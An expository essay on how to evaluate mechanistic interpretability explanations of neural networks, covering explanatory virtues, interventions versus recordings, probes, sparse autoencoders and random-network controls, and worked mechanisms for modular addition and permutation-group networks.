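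Finally, the framework follows Hempel in counting it as a virtue when an explanation appeals to general laws, in this case laws about neural networks, but it gives no formula for this virtue.

### Two quantities that always agree

Two further virtues divide log accuracy into parts. *Descriptiveness* measures how well E predicts each observation on its own, and equals Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | E). *Co-explanation* is the rest:

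log P(x | E) − Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | E).

It is positive when E makes the observations more probable together than they would be if they were unrelated.

For example, let A be 1 when a certain feature is active and 0 when it isn't, and let B be 1 when the network's verdict is positive and 0 when it is negative. Suppose that A and B agree on every review and that each is 1 half the time. One explanation treats them as independent, so it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Another links them, giving a probability of 1/2 to both being 1 and 1/2 to both being 0. For a single review, they score as follows:

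| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Log accuracy | −2 bits | −1 bit |
| Descriptiveness | −2 bits | −2 bits |
| Co-explanation | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both explanations predict each quantity equally well on its own, so the linked explanation's whole advantage comes from co-explanation. This advantage grows with the data, and after ten reviews the linked explanation makes the results 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as the independent one does. *Unification* is the expected co-explanation over possible data if E is true. Here it is also one bit for the linked explanation and zero for the independent one.

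However, A and B could be linked in several ways. If the feature causes the verdict, then A is 1 half the time and B copies it. If something earlier in the network causes both, such as a response to the word "horrible", then this third quantity is 1 half the time and both A and B copy it. In either case,

P(A = 1, B = 1) = P(A = 0, B = 0) = 1/2.

The two causal explanations therefore give the same probability to every possible set of recordings. They score equally on accuracy, precision, descriptiveness, co-explanation and unification. They also score equally on fruitfulness if the new data are more recordings, so running the network on another million reviews wouldn't distinguish them. Both describe a causal chain, so the framework's conditions for a valid explanation don't exclude either.

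Simplicity or prior probability could still break the tie, but they may favor different explanations. The explanation in which the feature causes the verdict is simpler, because it has two variables and the common-cause explanation has three. But a common cause may have a higher prior probability, because transformers have so many routes from early layers to later ones. Some rival explanations are also tied on both simplicity and prior probability.

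Ten interventions can distinguish the two explanations, which a million recordings can't do. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of ten reviews and sets the feature on or off accordingly. If the feature causes the verdict, all ten verdicts should match the tosses. If something earlier causes both the feature and the verdict, the verdicts should be independent of the tosses, and the chance that all ten match is 1 in 1,024.

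The framework can use this result. *Evaluating Explanations* defines x as observational data, but nothing in the formulas requires that. If x includes the results of interventions, accuracy will distinguish the two explanations. The paper also recognises the problem, noting that ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, perhaps because hot weather increases both, and it suggests interventions to test this.

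### How four methods rate

*Evaluating Explanations* uses a rubric, rather than the formulas, to rate four methods of explaining networks. Each method gets one of three grades for how far it rewards each virtue. A good grade therefore shows that a method favors explanations with the right qualities, but not that those explanations are true.

*Clustering* sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses the network's behaviour on a typical member to predict its behaviour on the rest. Researchers can test these predictions, and they can simplify the explanation by using fewer groups. But clustering gives no causal chain, so it fails one of the conditions for a valid explanation.

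SAEs do somewhat better. Researchers judge them mainly by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how few directions they need. SAEs also have some co-explanation, because the same dictionary must work for every activation at a layer. The main criticism is that their explanations are too easy to vary. Some features help reconstruct the activations but have little effect on the network's output, so their values are effectively free parameters. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary, or let more features be active at once, without a clear reason.

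Circuit analysis produces causal explanations, which researchers test by intervening on the network. They want a circuit to behave like the whole network, to keep doing so when they ablate parts of both, and to contain nothing unnecessary, though achieving all three isn't always possible. Circuits score poorly on unification, co-explanation and general laws because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. If the circuits for two related tasks share components, the usual methods don't rate them any higher for it. Yet there is evidence that models reuse some components, including induction heads (attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text), for many tasks.

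*Compact proofs* get the best ratings of the four methods. This method turns an explanation into a proof that the network performs at or above a certain level, and an explanation ranks higher if its proof is shorter or its guarantee is stronger. The ranking therefore rewards accuracy and simplicity directly, and an explanation that gets the causal structure wrong will generally not yield a useful guarantee. Compact proofs are also the only method to get even partial credit for general laws. But when the paper appeared in 2025, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models, so the method could not be used on most of the networks people want to understand.

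### A no-miracles argument for features

Scoring explanations makes most sense if the network contains something they can describe correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does, because in their view a network that generalises already contains an explanation, which researchers can extract.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from compression. Someone who has the equation for an ideal pendulum and its starting conditions can throw away the list of its positions. Training data contain regularities too, and a network can do well on new inputs only by capturing some of them. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, the *ur-explanation*. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation step by step. They admit that not every ur-explanation will be interesting, since a network may have memorised some answers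 or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

To support this view, they apply the no-miracles argument twice:

1. Trained networks predict new data extraordinarily well. This would be a miracle if their internal representations didn't at least roughly correspond to things in the world. So they probably do correspond, and there is an ur-explanation to find.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer very well, and the activations behave as representations when someone intervenes on them. This would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation. So it is probably close.

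Philosophers have examined the first step. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024), Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel ask whether AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeds because it accurately represents critical aspects of its subject. They answer that it may, but they conclude only that if the standard no-miracles argument is sound, so is a version for AI. Someone who rejects the standard argument can accept this and still doubt that AlphaFold2 represents anything.

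A follow-up, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), defends the weaker conclusion that successful networks contain "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. Its example is the weather-forecasting system GraphCast. This argument is meant to be more plausible than the earlier one and acceptable to both anti-realists and some realists. In the abstract of a talk titled *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, the speaker also announces two doubts about the original argument.

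There is also evidence that a network can predict well without capturing how its subject works. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a transformer trained on simulated orbits could predict the movements of planets but did not uncover the laws that govern them. Astronomers also predicted these movements for over a thousand years with a false model that used epicycles, small circles added to the planets' paths around the Earth. Dawid and Hartmann's repair of the argument assumes that a false account rarely succeeds, and cases like these make that harder to accept. A network may be especially likely to succeed for the wrong reasons when its test data resemble its training data, because shortcuts that work on one will usually work on the other.

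These doubts matter less for claims about circuits than they might seem to. If a network predicts orbits using something like epicycles, a researcher who finds them has explained the network correctly, even if they don't match anything in the world. So for claims about features, the first step only needs to establish that the network has internal variables to find. The argument from compression supports this more directly than the argument from miracles does.

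The second step is the one that would justify a researcher's explanation, and its premises already include interventions, because researchers have to ablate and patch activations to show that those activations are representations. If we relied on predicting activations alone, the argument would fail in the simple case above. An explanation in which the feature causes the verdict and one in which something earlier causes both would predict every activation equally well, so at least one false explanation would succeed without any miracle. Researchers have to intervene on the feature to rule out the common cause.

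Even with the requirement, a researcher can show that the network uses sentiment somewhere without showing that it uses sentiment as she describes. In the film review example, ablating the sentiment direction everywhere can't show whether the network stores a summary at the commas. She would have to test the activations at each step her explanation mentions. The no-miracles argument might then justify believing that the steps fit together as she says, even though she can't test every combination.

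The strength of this justification would depend on how often false explanations pass the same tests, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. The two incompatible explanations of one network both seemed valid, though at least one must be partly wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite statistical tests for circuits as one way to apply their argument, but caution that researchers may set the passing standard much too low. They regard one explanation of a network that does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) as faithful layer by layer. Other explanations predict the layers less well, and the network's performance changes noticeably when researchers replace part of its computation with one of them.

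They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique. The argument seems unable to show this, because if two explanations predict equally well, neither's success is more of a miracle than the other's.

### Signs of truth or conveniences for the reader

*Evaluating Explanations* defines virtues as properties that are signs of truth, and calls properties that scientists merely like "values". The definition leaves open whether simplicity and the other proposed virtues are signs of truth. For a detailed defence, the paper refers readers to a book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler.

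Accuracy is the easiest virtue to defend as a sign of truth. By Bayes' theorem, an explanation that makes the data more probable than its rivals do gains probability at their expense. Descriptiveness and co-explanation add up to log accuracy, so they are signs of truth for the same reason, but only when counted together. The psychologists Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo have pointed to conspiracy theories as an example of what happens when people value co-explanation too much. Such theories connect many odd facts through a hidden plot, but they need many extra assumptions to explain why nobody has exposed it.

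There is also a good argument that simplicity is a sign of truth. In any fixed language for writing explanations, only about two million explanations are 20 bits long or shorter. If a network's verdicts on 100 reviews were coin tosses, the chance that any of these explanations would fit all 100 would be less than one in 10²³. So a short explanation that fits has almost certainly picked up a real pattern. A 100-bit explanation might fit only because it lists the verdicts. But this argument shows only that the pattern is real, and several mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

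The most accurate account of a network is also one of the least simple. A complete record of its calculations on an input is accurate, precise, causal and falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* nevertheless denies that it is a good explanation, because it is extremely complex and predicts nothing new. If we prefer a short approximation over the full record, we do so because we can understand it and apply it to other inputs, not because it is more accurate.

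How simple an explanation is also depends on who reads it. Someone who has the concept of sentiment can describe a feature in one word, while someone without it might need a long list of examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation is relative to the reader's concepts and goals. A researcher who wants to steer a model roughly may accept a cruder explanation than a researcher who has to guarantee the model's safety. They also note that SAEs are less neutral than they look, because using one assumes that features lie along directions and that few are active at a time.

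Accuracy and fruitfulness are evidence that an explanation is true, whatever the reader's purposes. If the explanation makes a causal claim, the data must include interventions. Simplicity is evidence of truth only if simpler explanations of networks are more likely to be true. The score for being hard to vary relies on a strong version of this assumption. It ranks explanations exactly as Bayes' theorem would if each extra bit of complexity halved an explanation's prior probability, so we should trust the score only as far as we trust that prior.

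The best reason to expect simple explanations of networks is that generalising requires compression. However, what is simple for a network may not be simple for us. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the possibility of "alien concepts", which a network relies on but no person could understand. They conjecture that there are few or none, but say they offer no arguments for this. If they are wrong about a particular network, every explanation people can understand will leave out something important, and the simplest of those may still be false.

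## What can be concluded from activations without intervening

Recording activations is easy, and most proposed features begin as a pattern in recordings. A researcher might report that a probe predicts sentiment from layer 6 activations with 90% accuracy, or that a feature is most active on enthusiastic reviews. She might also find that a written description of the feature predicts where it is active, or that an SAE reconstructs the layer's activations well. None of these results can distinguish a feature that causes the model's verdict from one that only shares a cause with it. They can still support an information claim, but each result also has less interesting explanations that the researcher needs a control to rule out.

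### What probe accuracy measures

If a probe predicts a property on unseen examples better than guessing without the activations does, the activations carry information about that property. That is all the information claim means, so a probe is suitable for testing it.

It is harder to tell whether the activations hold the property in a form the network could easily use. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes a common view that probes should be simple, because a complex probe may largely learn the task itself. One control is to train the same probe on a version of the task with arbitrary labels, which it can only memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and learns arbitrary labels with 92% accuracy, while a small probe scores 94%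 and 60%. The large probe's selectivity is 5 points and the small probe's is 34, so the small probe is better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. *Pareto Probing* argues for judging probes on both accuracy and simplicity, because researchers can game either one when they consider it alone.

Even a simple, selective probe can't show that the network uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), tested whether networks encode only the properties they need. They studied verb tense and whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. For each property, they trained some networks on data where it couldn't help with the task and others on an ordinary sample. Networks can inherit such properties from pretrained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), so in one version the networks learned their embeddings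 from scratch. Probes performed about equally well whether or not the task required the property.

Ravichander and colleagues also built artificial datasets for four situations. An extra property was either random noise, irrelevant to the task but correlated with something else in the data, a partial alternative way to reach the right answer, or a complete one. A probe could succeed in all four situations, but using the property would help the network only in the last two.

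In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues directly tested whether BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, uses the properties that probes can read from its representations. They erased a property such as part of speech from the representation, passed the result to the layer that predicts the word, and measured how much the predictions changed. Erasing the properties that probes read most accurately did not change the predictions most, so probe accuracy did not indicate importance. They also found that a property could be easy to read without the model using it to predict words. They then used the method to reassess earlier probe-based claims about what each of BERT's layers does. Because their experiment intervenes on the representation, it shows more than any control on the probe itself could have shown.

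### Naming a feature from the texts that activate it

A probe starts from a property the researcher has chosen, whereas an SAE produces thousands of features that researchers must then name. To name a feature, they usually read only the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature whose 20 strongest examples are all enthusiastic film reviews may also activate weakly on recipes and weather reports. The check on the sentiment direction in GPT-2 had this limitation too, since GPT-4 judged only the tokens with the most extreme values.

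Nobody can read the examples for tens of thousands of features, so researchers have automated the reading. One language model writes a description of the feature from its strongest examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues recalculated the scores on randomly selected fragments of text to check that high scores did not depend on testing with top examples. They note that this probably underestimates the interpretability of SAE features, because these are rarely active on a random fragment.

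The score also depends on the texts where the feature is inactive. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical test with 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random passages that don't. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "incredible", but its description is "positive sentiment". All 50 active passages contain "incredible", so the judging model gets them right. If five of the random passages are positive, the model gets those wrong, and the description scores 95%. If the 50 inactive passages instead all praise something in other words, the model gets them all wrong, and the score falls to 50%.

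*Hard negatives* are texts that resemble the active ones but should leave the feature inactive if a rival description is right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label based only on selected examples as weak evidence for a description, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence. The strongest evidence includes hard negatives and counterexamples, and shows that the description doesn't fit similar features equally well. Even a description that passes these tests supports only an information claim.

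### Features in networks that have learned nothing

If a high interpretability score showed that an SAE had found something the network learned, SAEs trained on networks that have learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each normal model and on three versions with random weights: the model before any training, and two with new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, one of which kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by a new random vector every time the token appeared.

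For 100 features sampled from each SAE, a language model judged whether tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the feature. An interpretability score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance, which measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations, was also broadly similar for the trained and random networks. The gap in interpretability scores was wider in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks.

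A random network can produce interpretable features because it still gives each word a consistent representation. Suppose the input to a layer is

x = Dz + ε,

where z lists which of many possible features are present, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same features are present in new directions, where an SAE may be able to find them. For example, one feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "papers". The explaining model associated it with written documents, although the strongest example was about abrasive papers. The information claim is true, since the feature indicates that the word is present, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a concept of documents.

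Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is near zero if one token accounts for almost all of the activation. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, while in the random networks it generally stayed lower. Features with low entropy are easy to describe. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one sampled feature in the first layer had an entropy of 0.009 and an interpretability score of 0.961, while one in a late layer had an entropy of 0.738 and a score of 0.698. A trained network's more abstract features therefore do little to raise its average score. Features with both high entropy and high scores appeared only in the trained network, so researchers can detect the effects of training from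 recorded activations if they choose the right measure.

### Reconstruction and random dictionaries

Explained variance compares an SAE's reconstruction x̂ with the original activations x:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

The fraction of variance explained measures how much of the activations the whole dictionary preserves. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average. Researchers often go further and infer that the dictionary's individual directions are the network's own variables.

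Korznikov and colleagues tested this inference on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation, a list of 100 numbers, was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost exclusively the most common ones, and the best design recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%, but another recovered only three of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance.

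The test is demanding because it has 32 directions per dimension. Heap and colleagues ran an easier test, with two directions per dimension and about five active at a time, and their SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly under suitable settings. So an SAE that reconstructs activations well has sometimes also found the right directions. In a real network, however, nobody knows how many directions there are or how common each one is, and SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features.

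For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used randomised dictionaries as a control. They trained SAEs on language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with versions in which they had partly or wholly fixed some components at random values. Their headline results are as follows:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Randomised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
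| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy at classifying concepts from selected features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures overstate how well the random dictionaries perform, because the scores of 0.79 and 0.73 come from a version whose directions could move during training. Each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version could still learn a great deal, because a direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with whatever training pulls it towards. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

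When the directions were frozen at their initial values, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. An SAE with random activation patterns and trained directions did about as well, with explained variance of 0.60 and an editing score of 0.63, and roughly 30% of its features still had interpretability scores above 0.7. These measures distinguish a trained dictionary from a strictly random one, though random dictionaries score higher than many people would expect.

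Classifying concepts is a much weaker test. At one setting, the best single feature for each concept gave an average accuracy of 0.70 in both the trained SAE and the one with strictly random directions, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A researcher who searches 73,728 features for the one that best matches "sentiment" will probably find a fairly good match even if the SAE has not isolated the concept. She should run the same search on a random dictionary and report the difference. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

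### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with standard methods. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number, and some tests gave positive results by chance. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem and reproduce it with a randomly initialised BERT. They correlated many components of its activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of the correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. A researcher who runs 200 such tests on pure noise should expect about ten to pass.

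A standard statistical correction removes those false positives, but it doesn't help with a probe that really does predict sentiment from a random network. Such a probe can succeed because the average of a sentence's activations still reflects which words it contains. For this case, Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the result with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to B random networks and calculates

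p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or just under 5%.

They tried this with 100 random networks in each of three experiments. Probes for sentiment in film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% for probes on the random layers. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the random layers, and by the final layers the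 difference was far larger than chance variation among random networks would produce.

This test is evidence about where the information came from, not about whether the network uses it. The network may use a property that fails the test. For example, a trained BERT might rely heavily on the word "horrible" even though a random network preserves that word equally well. A property can also pass without being used, since training can produce information that nothing later in the network uses. What the test shows about the information's origin depends on what the researcher randomises. The place-name experiment measures what the trained layers add to the trained embeddings, whereas randomising the embeddings too would measure the effect of training as a whole.

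Méloux and colleagues see the test as a minimum standard and propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network, with weights μ for how much each one matters. She then specifies which kinds of explanation she will consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[D(network's true answer to q, e's answer to q)],

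where the average is over questions q weighted by μ. For a probe, each question asks for the label that goes with some activations, the permitted explanations might be linear classifiers, and D counts mistakes. L is then just the probe's error rate.

A probe is tested only on questions about labels, which show whether the activations contain information about sentiment. The claim that the network uses sentiment is about what would happen if sentiment changed, and a low error on the label questions doesn't guarantee a low error on questions about such changes. The researcher should also report how uncertain her estimate is and whether other explanations do equally well. She can still choose questions that favour her preferred explanation, as Méloux and colleagues admit, but readers will be able to see this.

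### What recordings can establish

Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their proposal because its purpose is to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Observational methods are most clearly useful for this kind of work. A researcher who had never thought of a sentiment feature could find one by reading the descriptions of an SAE's features, and then run the more demanding intervention experiments on a few candidates. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly think SAEs are most useful for open-ended discovery, and recommend starting with an ordinary supervised probe when the property is already known.

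Recordings can also refute a hypothesis. Everything a later layer computes in a forward pass comes from the activations before it, so if a whole layer carries no information about a property, no later layer can use that property. A failed probe isn't enough to show that the information is absent. For example, suppose the property is whether the two clauses of a review agree in sentiment, and the activations hold each clause's sentiment along its own direction. A linear probe can correctly classify at most three of the four combinations of positive and negative clauses, but a slightly more complex probe could classify all four. The argument applies only to a whole layer, because two components may each carry no information about a property and still determine it together.

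It is easier to refute a description of a feature. Suppose a feature is active on "an incredible film", and the candidate descriptions are positive sentiment, emotional language of any kind, talk about films, and the word "incredible". Two new texts can separate all four:

| Description | "a wonderful meal" | "a horrible film" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Active | Inactive |
| Emotional language | Active | Active |
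| Talk about films | Inactive | Active |
| The word "incredible" | Inactive | Inactive |

A real test would need many texts of each kind, but the researcher can exclude three of the four descriptions without changing anything inside the network.

Recordings can sometimes reveal part of what the network does. Suppose a probe can read a clause's sentiment from the activations at the comma that ends it, and the sentiment can't be inferred from the comma's position or the surrounding punctuation. Then attention must have brought the information there, so recordings alone can support the claim that the network copies sentiment-related information to the comma. Tigges and colleagues needed patching to determine whether later heads use the information at the comma.

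## Deriving a mechanism from the weights

In a small enough network, a researcher can sometimes find out by calculation, without patching anything, whether later parts use what earlier parts have computed, because she knows every weight. Consider a network with one hidden layer that receives two inputs, x and y, and gives each possible answer z a score:

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

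Here lᵢ(x) and rᵢ(y) are the two inputs' contributions to neuron i, uᵢ(z) is the weight from that neuron to answer z, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 for some answer, ablating it lowers that answer's score by exactly 6. We can calculate this without running the ablation. If a neuron's weights to all the answers are zero, it is causally irrelevant on every input, which no experiment on a sample of inputs could establish.

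The conclusion of this kind of argument follows by arithmetic, so it is not an inference to the best explanation. We can use it to predict what an experiment would find without running one. But the effect is much harder to calculate in a deeper network, because later layers respond to the change. A list of such facts about 128 neurons is also not yet an algorithm. To get a mechanism from the weights, someone has to find a shorter description of the weights.

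### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known example is a network that does modular addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71 with a modulus of 113. The sum is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

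Nanda and colleagues claim that the trained network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For a modulus P and a frequency k, let w = 2πk/P. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

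Suppose the modulus is 5 and the network has to add 3 and 4. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. The second step gives

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) ≈ −0.809,

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) ≈ 0.588.

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is two units around the circle. The third step then gives the following scores:

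| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The highest score goes to 2, which is the remainder when we divide 7 by 5.

With a modulus of 113, the peak at a single frequency is too flat. At k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and each neighbour scores about −2.

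The evidence for the first and last steps came mostly from the weights. The embedding matrix, which turns each number into a list of 128 activations, contains significant waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The map from the 512 MLP neurons to the scores is almost entirely made up of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. What remains after removing these has less than 0.55% of the map's size. It follows that changes to the neurons outside the ten directions can hardly affect the scores, whatever the input. (The network also has a path around the MLP, but it barely uses it.)

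For the middle step, Nanda and colleagues relied on recordings of the neurons' activations. Along each of the ten directions, the predicted cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained 93–98% of the variance in these activations.

They then checked the mechanism with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. Restricting the neurons' activations to the ten directions halved the loss, and removing those directions made the network worse than guessing. The ablations of the ten directions add little to what the weights had already shown, since a map made up of ten directions can't respond to anything else. The weights had not settled whether simple formulas in sines and cosines, which most of the neurons roughly followed, could stand in for the neurons. Replacing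 433 neurons with these formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

This still leaves open how the neurons multiply cosines, because a ReLU does not multiply anything. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues later found an answer for networks trained on modular arithmetic, which Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, summarise. Write the two inputs and the candidate answer as angles x, y and z. Different neurons shift the angles by different amounts φ, and adding up many neurons approximates an integral:

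∫ cos(z + 2φ) · ReLU[cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ)] dφ ∝ |cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z).

The last factor provides the peak the algorithm needs. The factor before it is close to zero when x and y are about half a turn apart, so a network with a single frequency would fail on those pairs. This is a second reason such networks need several frequencies.

The mechanism also helped explain the delay in training. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores of earlier versions of the network and measured the loss on the training data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, this loss rose while the network's ordinary loss stayed flat on both training pairs and new pairs. So the network was already replacing memorised answers with the circular algorithm before its behaviour changed. Like Neptune's moon, this is evidence beyond the facts that first suggested the hypothesis.

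### Two mechanisms for reordering five objects

Numbers under modular addition form a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo without leaving the set. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another group. A network can learn to take two reorderings and output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. Two teams studied small networks with the same design trained on this task and reported different mechanisms.

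Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A matrix ρ(a) can represent each reordering a, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ρ(ab). On this account, the network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. When c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, and the trace is at its largest. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and a rotation by θ has a trace of 2cos θ, so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

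The evidence from Chughtai and colleagues looked strong. In the network they examined most closely, the input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from two families of matrices. The matrices in one family are four by four, and those in the other are single numbers, +1 or −1, depending on whether the reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Ablating the part of the neurons' activations that matched the four-by-four ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Ablating the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately made no difference. But Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication.

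Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and "came to completely different conclusions". On their account, the network uses neurons that test for *cosets* and doesn't multiply matrices. An example of a coset is the set of all reorderings that move the object in one given place to another.

For example, a neuron might test whether the two reorderings together move an object from place A to place B. They do if the first moves the object from A to some middle place and the second moves it from there to B. Suppose the second reordering contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on which of the five places it sends to B. The first contributes the negative of the number for the place where it sends the object from A. If the two middle places match, the contributions cancel and the neuron is inactive. Otherwise, the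 sum is positive or negative. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so another neuron with reversed signs is needed to detect those cases. When either neuron is active, the network lowers the scores of the answers that move the object from A to B. There are 25 combinations of A and B, and the tests for all of them together pick out one reordering.

Stander and colleagues also had evidence from weights and interventions. Almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets. The network also responded to a series of interventions as they expected.

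### What both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same task and found that, in all of them, the neurons' weights were both made of matrix entries and nearly constant on cosets. So both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons together produce the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues had left out the ReLUs. The coset account left many weights unspecified, and some ways of filling them in would produce a network that performs badly.

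Looking at the weights again, Wu and colleagues noticed that each group of neurons uses a small set of points that the matrices only ever swap among themselves. For the four-dimensional matrices, there are five such points, spaced evenly on a sphere. (In three dimensions, four evenly spaced points would form a tetrahedron.) The group has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points b and b′, and it gives candidate z the score

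−Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] · ReLU[a · (b − b′)],

where the sum runs over all pairs and a is a fixed vector. If z is right, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ changes nothing and its matrix leaves every point where it is. Pairs in which b and b′ are the same point contribute nothing, because the ReLU is zero. For two different points of length one, b · b′ is −1/4, the lowest value any pair can have, so every remaining term is as favourable as possible. A wrong z moves some point b′ onto a different point b, where the product is 1, and this usually lowers the score. No wrong answer can score higher than the right one.

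This accounts for both earlier findings. The weights contain matrix entries because the matrices move the points, and they are constant on cosets because all the reorderings in a coset move a particular point to the same place. It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one family of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of points for the common family has five members and needs 25 of the network's 128 neurons, whereas the smallest set for the other has ten and needs 100.

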